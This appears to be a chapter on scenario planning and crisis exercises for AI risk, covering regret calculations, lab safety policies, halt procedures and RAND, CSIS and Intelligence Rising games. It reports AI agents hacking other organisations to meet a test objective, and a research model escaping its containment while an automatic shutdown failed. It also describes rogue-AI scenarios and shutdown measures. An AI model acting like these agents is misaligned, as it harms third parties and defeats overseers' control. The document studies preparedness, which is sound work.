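A lab willing to assign probabilities to the scenarios can calculate expected scores instead. The portfolio's expected score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × (−8) = 5.5, the highest of the three.

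### What each rule assumes

Minimising the worst regret requires no probabilities, which suits planners in Shell's tradition. But it gives a future with a one in a thousand chance as much weight as one with an even chance, so the result depends heavily on which futures the planners include.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a fourth strategy, borrowing heavily to race even faster, which scores 16, 0 and −40. Few boards would choose it, but it raises the best score in the easy future from 10 to 16. The worst regret from slowing therefore rises to 13 while the portfolio's stays at 10, so the portfolio now wins.

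Comparing strategies by expected score makes sense only if the odds are roughly right and good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Those assumptions are reasonable for an insurer with a million policies, but a lab gets only one try, and people outside the company would bear much of the loss. The ranking also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the portfolio scored worse than −26 in the very hard future, and racing worse still, slowing would have the highest expected score even with a 10 per cent chance of that future.

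The lab doesn't need exact odds, however. If the easy and middling futures stay in the same proportion to each other, the portfolio is the better choice until the chance of the very hard future reaches about 24 per cent. Above that, slowing is better. Two executives who put that chance at 5 and 15 per cent would choose the same strategy, so they don't need to agree on the number. If they put it at 15 and 40 per cent, they would choose different strategies, so the disagreement is worth settling.

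### Robust decision making

A planning team can check nine combinations of strategy and scenario by hand, but needs a computer to check nine thousand. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a method for doing this, which they called robust decision making.

Analysts build a model of the problem and agree with the decision makers on the goals, the options and the uncertain factors. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors on a computer. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the option to deal with it, and run the model again. They consider probabilities last, asking how likely the conditions for failure would have to be before a different option became better. The 24 per cent in the lab's case comes from a small version of this calculation.

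In 2010 Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves published a study applying the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's existing long-term plan against hundreds of futures. It did badly mainly in futures that combined a drier climate, a cut in imported water caused by climate change, and less rain soaking into the local groundwater basin. Versions that the agency would revise as conditions changed did better, especially if it also started saving water early.

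Kahn had rebelled against RAND's use of computers to pick the best option, whereas Lempert and his colleagues used them to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Their method still needs a model, which a water agency can build from decades of rainfall records. Nobody has a comparable model of how hard alignment is or what Congress will do, so a lab can follow the same steps but would gain little from the method's precision.

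### Reversible steps, bets and signposts

An option is easier to accept if the lab can reverse it. A lab can end a hiring freeze in a month or release a model it has held back. But it can't take back a model it has let the public download, and leaving a ten-year data centre contract would be expensive. Planners therefore try to take reversible steps early and delay commitments that are hard to reverse until they know more. The baker's short lease with an option to extend does both. Delay is also risky, though, since somebody else may rent the shop.

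Planners use signposts to know when to change course. Signposts are observable events, chosen in advance, that show which scenario is coming about. A useful signpost also needs an agreed response and an owner who checks for it and has the authority to act. "Watch for signs that alignment is hard" lacks both. A better version might be "If a model hides what it is doing in the quarterly deception test, the head of evaluations stops its training that day, and only the board can restart it."

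The event also has to be more common in one future than in the others, or seeing it won't help the lab work out which future it is in. Suppose models fail the deception test 80 per cent of the time if alignment is very hard and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the lab starts with a 10 per cent chance of the very hard future, one failure raises that chance to about 47 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.17), well past the 24 per cent at which slowing becomes the better choice.

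Suppose the lab begins with the portfolio and switches to slowing if the model fails, early enough to get the full benefit. Its scores become 6.6, 6.8 and 0, which gives a worst regret of 3.4 and an expected score of about 6. That beats all three fixed strategies on both measures, so the lab no longer has to trade one against the other. But the improvement depends on managers switching as planned. If they ignored half of the failures, the score in the very hard future would drop from 0 to −4.

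### The labs' safety frameworks

AI labs' safety frameworks already pair signposts with promised responses. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains what the company calls "if-then" commitments, such as adding stricter safeguards if a model becomes able to help make biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share.

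OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model that reaches a "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

Some of these promises held. Anthropic (2026) says it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given a model.

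Other promises were harder to keep or even to check. In its first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, which matters little. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that teams would not rush them. A more serious problem was that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

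Williams and Freund add that the policy gave the company a reason not to look too hard for signs that a model had passed a high threshold, because that finding would have brought on expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same risk arises whenever the people monitoring a signpost would also bear the burden of responding, which is a reason to give the monitoring to someone outside the company. Anthropic had also left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, so those signposts had no planned response.

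### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes, that the system in its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company probably couldn't meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that found the top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

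The last reason is odd on its own, because the company had promised to pause in exactly the case where it couldn't put the safeguards in place. The argument depends on the claim about rivals. Anthropic says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

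This changes one number in the payoff table. Slowing scores 2 in the future where alignment is very hard only if it does some good there. If rivals race on regardless, a lab that slows may achieve little. If that score falls below −1, the portfolio has the smaller worst regret. So the dispute is largely about how much good one lab does by slowing, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could replace top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. The policy doesn't promise a delay if a careless rival is close behind, although that is the situation the company says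 it is preparing for. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports and a list of dated safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. It met one of these goals, building an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, in October, nearly three months early.

The change drew strong criticism. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any lab's safety promises. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself. They also think a real pause would have been a more credible warning than a published report, and could have moved governments to act. They argue that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation.

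On balance, though, they accepted the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, but the second version extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Their view is fair to the 2026 document, but it also supports the critics' main point that the earlier promise was weaker than it looked.

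A scenario set might have exposed the weakness in 2023. Anthropic hoped that by the time the most demanding safeguards came due, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. The policy depended on that future, much as Fazer's strategy depended on unwritten assumptions. Testing it against a future in which governments held back and rivals kept going would have raised the question of what to do in that case, years before it became urgent. The escape clause shows that someone had thought about reckless rivals, but Anthropic set no signpost for the politics, such as a date by which it would reconsider if no law had passed.

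Anthropic has since held back models without a promise that required it to. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had suspended some training after AI agents hacked into other organisations' systems. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its next model so that researchers could develop new protections. He said he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

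The delay is some evidence against the claim that a lab can't hold back alone, but six weeks is short and OpenAI had recently held back a model too. The delay is also an incomplete signpost, because it has a date, an owner and a response but no stated measure of what would satisfy Amodei. He has, however, moved towards his critics on regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation on AI.

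### OpenAI's pause and the halt procedure

OpenAI's largest stoppages in 2026 followed incidents. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI suspended some of its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. It also set out a new procedure for when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

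Five weeks later, on 20 September, a research model got limited access to the internet from an environment meant to be closed off. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timing. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. The signpost worked and had an owner, but the response took about five times as long as the new rule allowed.

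OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one. During the pause it also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

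The company has since built a central system for stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. If it had existed and worked on 20 September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once, the model would have stopped within about 19 minutes of the trigger. Most of that time would have been spent on detection, which a faster shutdown doesn't shorten. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now also pauses the work automatically if a frontier research model reaches the internet.

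OpenAI's rule for restarting a model is less exact than its rule for stopping one. Staff have a deadline for stopping a model, but the standard for restarting it is "confident", and OpenAI has not said what evidence would be enough. Models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the pause ended, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any training run of this kind continues. It describes a full safety case, a rigorous argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as an aspiration.

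## Running a crisis tabletop exercise

When a research model escaped on 20 September, OpenAI found out that its automatic shutdown didn't work, and someone needed two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. A tabletop exercise might have exposed the delay, but not the broken shutdown, because the players only discuss what they would do. The organiser can announce that the shutdown has failed and ask the person in charge what she would do next. If she has to ring several colleagues to find out who has access, the exercise has revealed a likely source of delay.

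Some of the most detailed public accounts of AI crisis exercises come from RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Players spend two hours simulating a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In October 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on one scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, which RAND had run four times with different players.

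### The objective

An exercise can train the players, test a plan, or reveal what nobody has planned for. Organisers need to choose an aim because each calls for different materials. A hospital testing its emergency plan, for example, should give players the plan and watch them try to follow it.

Smith and colleagues at RAND argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are so large and so uncertain that Washington will probably make most of its policy by reacting to crises. To find gaps, they asked which judgements officials would have to make in a crisis, which capabilities officials would wish they had, and which playbooks (written plans for who does what) to draft now.

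The format is short because of this aim. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many kinds of people and collect a wide range of ideas. The exercise has less depth, though, because players cannot learn a job in two hours.

The team focused on the danger of people losing control of AI. It acknowledged that nobody knows how this might happen, but thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the focus. Some of the centre's donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, have long funded work on that danger, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

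Players may enjoy a tabletop exercise that has a muddled objective, but a week later the organiser can't name anything that anyone will do differently.

### Players and roles

RAND's format needs 10 to 16 players. In Robot Insurgency, each player took the role of a member of the Principals Committee, and the facilitator played the national security adviser, who had called the meeting. RAND asked for light role-play, so players represented the interests of their post without imitating anyone who had held it.

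The value of the results depends most on who plays. Of the 50 players in the four groups, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group had nine junior analysts among its 12 players, while another had no analysts. Any point on which all four groups agreed is therefore better evidence of how people who study AI think than of what a cabinet would do.

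RAND did not choose the officials at random. It started with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added officials from agencies with national security duties, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Players like these can have a useful discussion in two hours, but a treasury secretary who had never thought about AI might spend the first hour refusing to believe that software could be responsible for the crisis.

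When an organiser leaves out an important role, players also tend to produce a plan that depends on the consent of people nobody is playing. Nobody in Robot Insurgency played an AI lab, a robot manufacturer or the Chinese government. All four groups wanted companies to help shut down dangerous machines and wanted China to cooperate, and no player could refuse for them.

### The opening briefing

An expert describes the crisis and answers questions. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today, except for the changes described in the briefing. This way, players don't have to learn an invented world.

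In Robot Insurgency, nobody knows who attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The players' staffs have prepared options ranging from military action against suspected governments to shutting down digital systems.

RAND deliberately withheld the attacker's identity from the players, which shaped much of the exercise. Smith and colleagues report as their first key finding that players urgently wanted to know who was responsible. This is unsurprising, and it deserves less weight than how the players acted without knowing, which the organisers had not scripted. Organisers can also easily give the secret away, for example by printing "Robot Insurgency" on the invitation.

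A briefing can also give players too much or too little. If the staff options are too polished, players just pick one, and if the facts are too thin, they are still asking what happened when they should be deciding what to do. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the meetings, but the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

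### Turns and injects

After the first discussion, the organisers move the clock forward and give the players new information, called an inject. In Robot Insurgency, a week has passed and investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Revealing that a rogue AI was responsible for the attack is a good inject because it can make sensible advice dangerous. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the US to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the US would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the US would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A group that had recommended mobilising against Beijing in the first turn now had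 to ask for its help. Doubling the number of dead would have frightened the players more without changing what they should do.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have reached, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. They called these "no-regret" options. Scenario planners do something similar when they compare strategies across a set of scenarios.

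Like RAND's exercises of the 1990s, this exercise follows a fixed story. A group that recommends isolating every suspect data centre on the first day still learns a week later that the agents are everywhere. RAND can therefore compare groups, but it can't learn whether a good first decision would have helped. Organisers need a strategy game to find that out. In a tabletop exercise, the warning sign is a player asking in the second turn whether any of the group's recommendations were carried out.

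### Facilitation

RAND's facilitator leads the group from objectives to options to consequences, and has to finish with a recommendation for the president. If two briefings, the questions and a look back take 40 minutes of a two-hour session, 14 players share the remaining 80, which is less than six minutes each. A talkative former official can use up several people's share.

The facilitator's hardest decision is when to stop the discussion and demand an answer. If they do it too early, the recommendation will hide disagreement, and if they wait too long, the group will say it needs more information, which doesn't help a president responding to 26 deaths. The facilitator can help keep junior players from simply agreeing with the most senior person in the room by having everyone write down a recommendation before anyone speaks.

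Groups can also agree on wording without settling the underlying question. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed what the government should tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, as in wartime civil defence, and perhaps to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messaging, but neither decided whether it should tell people to destroy their robots.

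### Note-taking

A notetaker at each RAND exercise records the issues that players struggle with and the capabilities and playbooks they ask for, explicitly or implicitly. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the exercise read the notes and choose the key issues themselves, without a vote by the players.

The headings on the notetaker's form largely determine what gets recorded. RAND's three headings work well for recording what participants want, but less well for recording who changed their mind, what persuaded them, or how long a group took to decide, which may be the most useful things to know about people in a crisis. Organisers who have made this mistake discover it when they start writing up the exercise and find plenty of proposals in their notes but no decisions.

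It also helps to report how many people or groups raised a point, since "participants said" could mean two people or forty. Smith and colleagues often use such phrases, but they usually add how many of the four groups raised the point. All four groups planned a response that relied on coordinating with companies, other governments and civil society. Only one noticed that a rogue AI in control of so many networks would probably have compromised the telephones and email needed for that coordination. This problem undermines all four plans, which is a good reason to run a scenario more than once and not to rank ideas by how many groups had them.

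### The debrief

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to judge their first response with hindsight. In some runs, RAND also returns them to the time before the crisis and asks what could have prevented or softened it, as it did in its 1990s exercises. This step is the easiest to cut when a session is running late, but without it organisers get advice only on surviving the crisis.

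During the crisis, all four groups wanted the power to turn machines off. In two runs, players then looked back and considered how a government would install shutdown switches in advance, and they began to worry about security and civil rights. They also doubted that officials could work with all the companies that put networked controls in their products. Some thought the switch would have to be physically part of the machine, since a software switch might not work once an attacker had broken in. A group that had spent the whole two hours in the crisis could easily have recommended shutdown switches for everything.

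### The after-action report

The writers of an after-action report have to decide how far to go beyond what the players did. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues move from the players' discussion to their own conclusions with phrases such as "this implies a need", so a careful reader can usually separate the two:

| What players did or said | What the analysts inferred |
|---|---|
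| All four groups doubted that the government could shut down networked machines on a large scale | The government needs to know which machines are in use, and may need shutdown switches and manual backups |
| All four feared further attacks, and said that not knowing about them would push them towards more aggressive action | The government needs to find out quickly which weakness the attackers used and how common it is |
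| Two groups discussed how the public would react | The government needs to track the public's mood and its view of the threat |

The first column is evidence only of what these 50 people said in an invented crisis. The second is expert judgement. Some of it is easy to accept, but two conversations are a weak basis for a programme to monitor the national mood.

Players also made many requests of their own, including faster analysis of AI models, backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications, a private channel to Beijing, and a way to strike back at the rogue agents. Their ideas for striking back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In every run, some players also wanted to develop AI quickly for defence, which would be hard to combine with shutting systems down.

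The players didn't have to choose between these requests, such as backup systems for hospitals and a team that traces cyberattacks, so we can't infer much about their priorities from the list. As a better test, Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of the capabilities already in place to see whether the players do better. If a group that can trace the attack in an hour still recommends mobilising against China, then faster attribution was not the main thing it lacked. They also suggest giving players a draft playbook to criticise.

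The rogue AI in the exercise never communicated, and players said they needed to understand its psychology. The motive was clearer in a real case in July 2026. According to *Red Kraken*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did it to accomplish the objective of a test they were taking. Officials facing a similar incident might do better to ask the developer what task the AI had been given than to try to analyze its psychology.

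### A race with China and an accidental pandemic

By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven, who works on the series. That works out to about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

The Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed what it claims is the AGI threshold and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first had to judge whether either claim was credible. They often recommended more investment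 and looser energy regulation, and they saw chances to give labs access to sensitive or classified data.

Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the dangers of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted faster and more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures, and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China.

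This is the most useful result in the series. The first disagreement is partly about values, so more research may not end it. But whether an early lead would last is a factual question, and a government can commission work on it now, before the answer is urgent. The scenario leans towards a race, though. Players hear that China is sprinting and that an American company wants help, so it is natural for them to ask how to help it. If the company asked for permission to stop, they would probably make different recommendations.

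RAND ran its Viral Uplift tabletop exercise ten times, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that players disagreed about whether AI completely changes the biological threat or only makes the existing one worse. They also argued over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

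Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning highest among the capabilities. A government would want this against any new virus, including a natural one, so it can act without settling the argument about AI. The choice also slightly weakens the case for the exercise, since public health experts have recommended the same thing for years without an AI scenario.

### European cabinets and FlowGPT

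The series expanded to Europe in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

In the exercise, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer and called it a strategic asset, so acting against the company means damaging it and admitting the government's own failure. The European players had to deal with their own mistake, which most cabinets would find more familiar than the outside enemy or company in need of help in RAND's American scenarios.

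In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the same abilities and few safety limits. Until then, ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but now the criminals can switch to the open model. The inject removes the players' best tool, so they have to think about protecting the victims as well as controlling the supplier. The order probably matters, because if the open model had come first, some cabinets might have seen no point in confronting FlowGPT's developer.

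Shamir and colleagues report that players, who were senior officials in three countries, spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed threshold for when AI incidents become a national crisis. This is strong evidence because it comes from what the officials did during play. The players wanted a signpost, with the response agreed beforehand. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and relied on what its developer told them. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad public warning or silence, and they argued over whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

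The scenario seems to weaken the proposal that governments use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers. The government in the scenario had already paid for FlowGPT, but its ministers still knew only what the company chose to share. The money would have helped only if the contract had given the government a right to that information.

### What players keep asking for

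Players in all of these exercises faced a technical question they wanted to answer and couldn't: whether China's timetable was realistic, whether a company really had AGI, who was behind an attack, or how dangerous FlowGPT was. They also repeatedly found that they depended on private companies for expertise or information and had less time than official procedures require.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND supplied the method each time, and the method builds scenarios around doubtful claims and sudden deadlines, so players complain about uncertainty and time pressure. People who can ask for anything will also nearly always ask for more information. A fairer test would include a scenario in which the technical facts were clear from the start. If players still couldn't act, the obstacle would be political or legal, and a team of government AI experts wouldn't remove it.

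The disagreements are more informative. Players in Two Moonshots were divided over whether to compete or cooperate with China, and in Robot Insurgency the choice depended on who had launched the attack. A real committee may have to make that choice in a single meeting. This supports the players' suggestion of a channel to Beijing, which a government can set up before a crisis without deciding whether it will compete or cooperate.

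### A loss of control at a lab

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a different kind of exercise, which the American think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading lab might have lost control of an AI system. Later updates added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

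Some participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's. So the American teams had to deal with other players who could refuse them, and RAND's players did not have to. But the organisers put a lab accident, foreign sabotage and a Chinese breakthrough into a single session, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a team's difficulties.

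One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place" for such events, neither a plan nor a manual, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. The organisers concluded that existing models for crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. They may be right, but their account gives the questions the teams argued over but none of their decisions. The players had also started the day with the institute's research on AI risks, which would have encouraged them to see the problem as the institute does.

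### From a first exercise to a written plan

The American government's exercises started earlier and had a narrower purpose. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the joint exercise that OpenAI joined, a four-hour session with more than 50 AI experts at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, the participants also included companies such as Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department. They worked through a simulated attack on a system that uses AI and practised sharing information about it.

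The main result was modest. A CISA official told Axios that the agency had learned whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong, and that the companies had learned whom to contact in government. Knowing this could save hours in a real attack, and it doesn't depend on any theory of AGI. CISA didn't disclose the scenario at the time but has since put it online, so others can run it.

CISA then drafted a playbook for handling such incidents together and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that use AI. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, according to CISA, which then released the playbook and promised regular updates. RAND proposed the same sequence for its own series, with a first exercise to find the gaps and a later one to test a plan. As of September 2025, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC)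 Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* still listed only those two exercises. That is a long gap for a plan about AI, because by 2026 labs were dealing with AI agents that attacked other companies of their own accord, whereas CISA's exercises had covered incidents in which an AI system was the target.

### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. CSIS organised the event with members of two House committees. The lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

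The CSIS tabletop exercise was closer to a strategy game. In its scenario, set in summer 2027, Chinese forces have surrounded Taiwan and are preparing to disrupt the transport that American troops would need. Each side spread tokens across ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo, and won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken, the attacking side, concentrated on West Coast ports, which caused delays of three to five days, then moved on to commercial software and data that nobody had protected.

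Some of that outcome follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker can see the defences first. To win all ten targets, the attacker would have to match the defender's 30 tokens and add three on each target, which comes to 60. The five targets that need the fewest tokens therefore take at most 30 in total, so the attacker can always win at least five, whatever defence the lawmakers choose. Playing still taught the lawmakers something about which targets they had overlooked, since CSIS reports that they left key commercial services exposed.

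The recommendations go much further than the game can support. CSIS wants Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, extend security grants to states and cities, and pay for more games with AI opponents. It also suggests that Congress work with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS" to test bills through such games, which would benefit CSIS. The proposals may be sensible, but three moves with tokens couldn't show whether a grant programme works.

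CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but it had no real Chinese planner to compare the agent with. Red Kraken's moves resembled past Chinese operations, as expected, because the agent was trained on them, but a government planning a war over Taiwan might prefer to do something new.

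## Running a strategy game between rival labs and states

In a strategy game, players can see their own plan fail when an opponent exploits their mistakes. In one game, Red Kraken attacked commercial software after the lawmakers left it unprotected. RAND's crisis discussions have no such opponent.

Suppose one team plays an American lab that wants to spend six months checking its newest model. Teams choose their moves in secret, so it doesn't know whether the Chinese lab is also checking its model or is about to release it. The team has a fixed number of researchers, and anyone who checks this model isn't building the next one. Once the lab releases the model, a written rule, a dice roll or the game master's judgement determines whether it was safe. The game master runs the game and responds for any part of the world that no team plays. In a discussion, the same players could recommend both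 caution and speed, as some of RAND's did, without having to choose.

### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and two researchers at Oxford began using role-play to think about the future of AI. For two years the sessions had almost no rules: players picked roles and did what they liked, and the game master decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes one game whose story ended in 2035. Unemployment stood at 17 per cent, but most people were content thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. People disagreed about whether a newly built AGI was safe, and insiders' confidence that it was ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

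Avin and colleagues then wrote rules for what became Intelligence Rising. Its four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. The 2020 version had eight players: a president and a defence minister for each government, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for both Alphabet and Tencent. Players sometimes formed alliances across teams, for example between the two heads of research.

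Each turn the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the game master works out all the results at once. A team can take at most two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, such as a treaty, an export ban or a spying operation. It also divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret, in which case the game master tells only that team the results.

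A technology tree sets the order in which teams can make discoveries. In the online version of the game, which dates from the pandemic, the tree has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either an AGI that pursues goals or a collection of AI services that could change society just as much.

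In the 2020 version, dice rolls determined whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of "talent" a team assigned to a project. Suppose a project succeeds if any die shows a six. A company that puts six units into a more capable model has a 67 per cent chance of a breakthrough that turn (1 − (5/6)^6). If it moves three of them to safety work, the chance falls to 42 per cent, while its rival may not have moved any talent to safety.

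The game master tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Moves change these totals, which help decide whether later moves work. Teams' AI products also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use their moves to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but under some conditions everybody loses. Every team therefore has reasons both to race and to stop the race, which is roughly how the designers see the real world.

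### What happened in 43 games

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the three learned. A colleague who had not run any of the games gave each of them a summary of their own session notes. Each wrote a list of lessons alone, and the three then sorted the lessons into groups together.

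In most games, the companies advanced faster than governments could plan for or regulate. Governments usually responded after harm had appeared, and even their early policies often didn't go far enough. Players reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cyberattacks mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

Teams often began cooperating late in the game. Avin and colleagues had already noticed that in almost every game, players put all the research money they could afford into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. Teams that had spied on or sabotaged each other could still cooperate once they saw a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology close to completion. Agreements were easier to reach when teams had started cooperating early.

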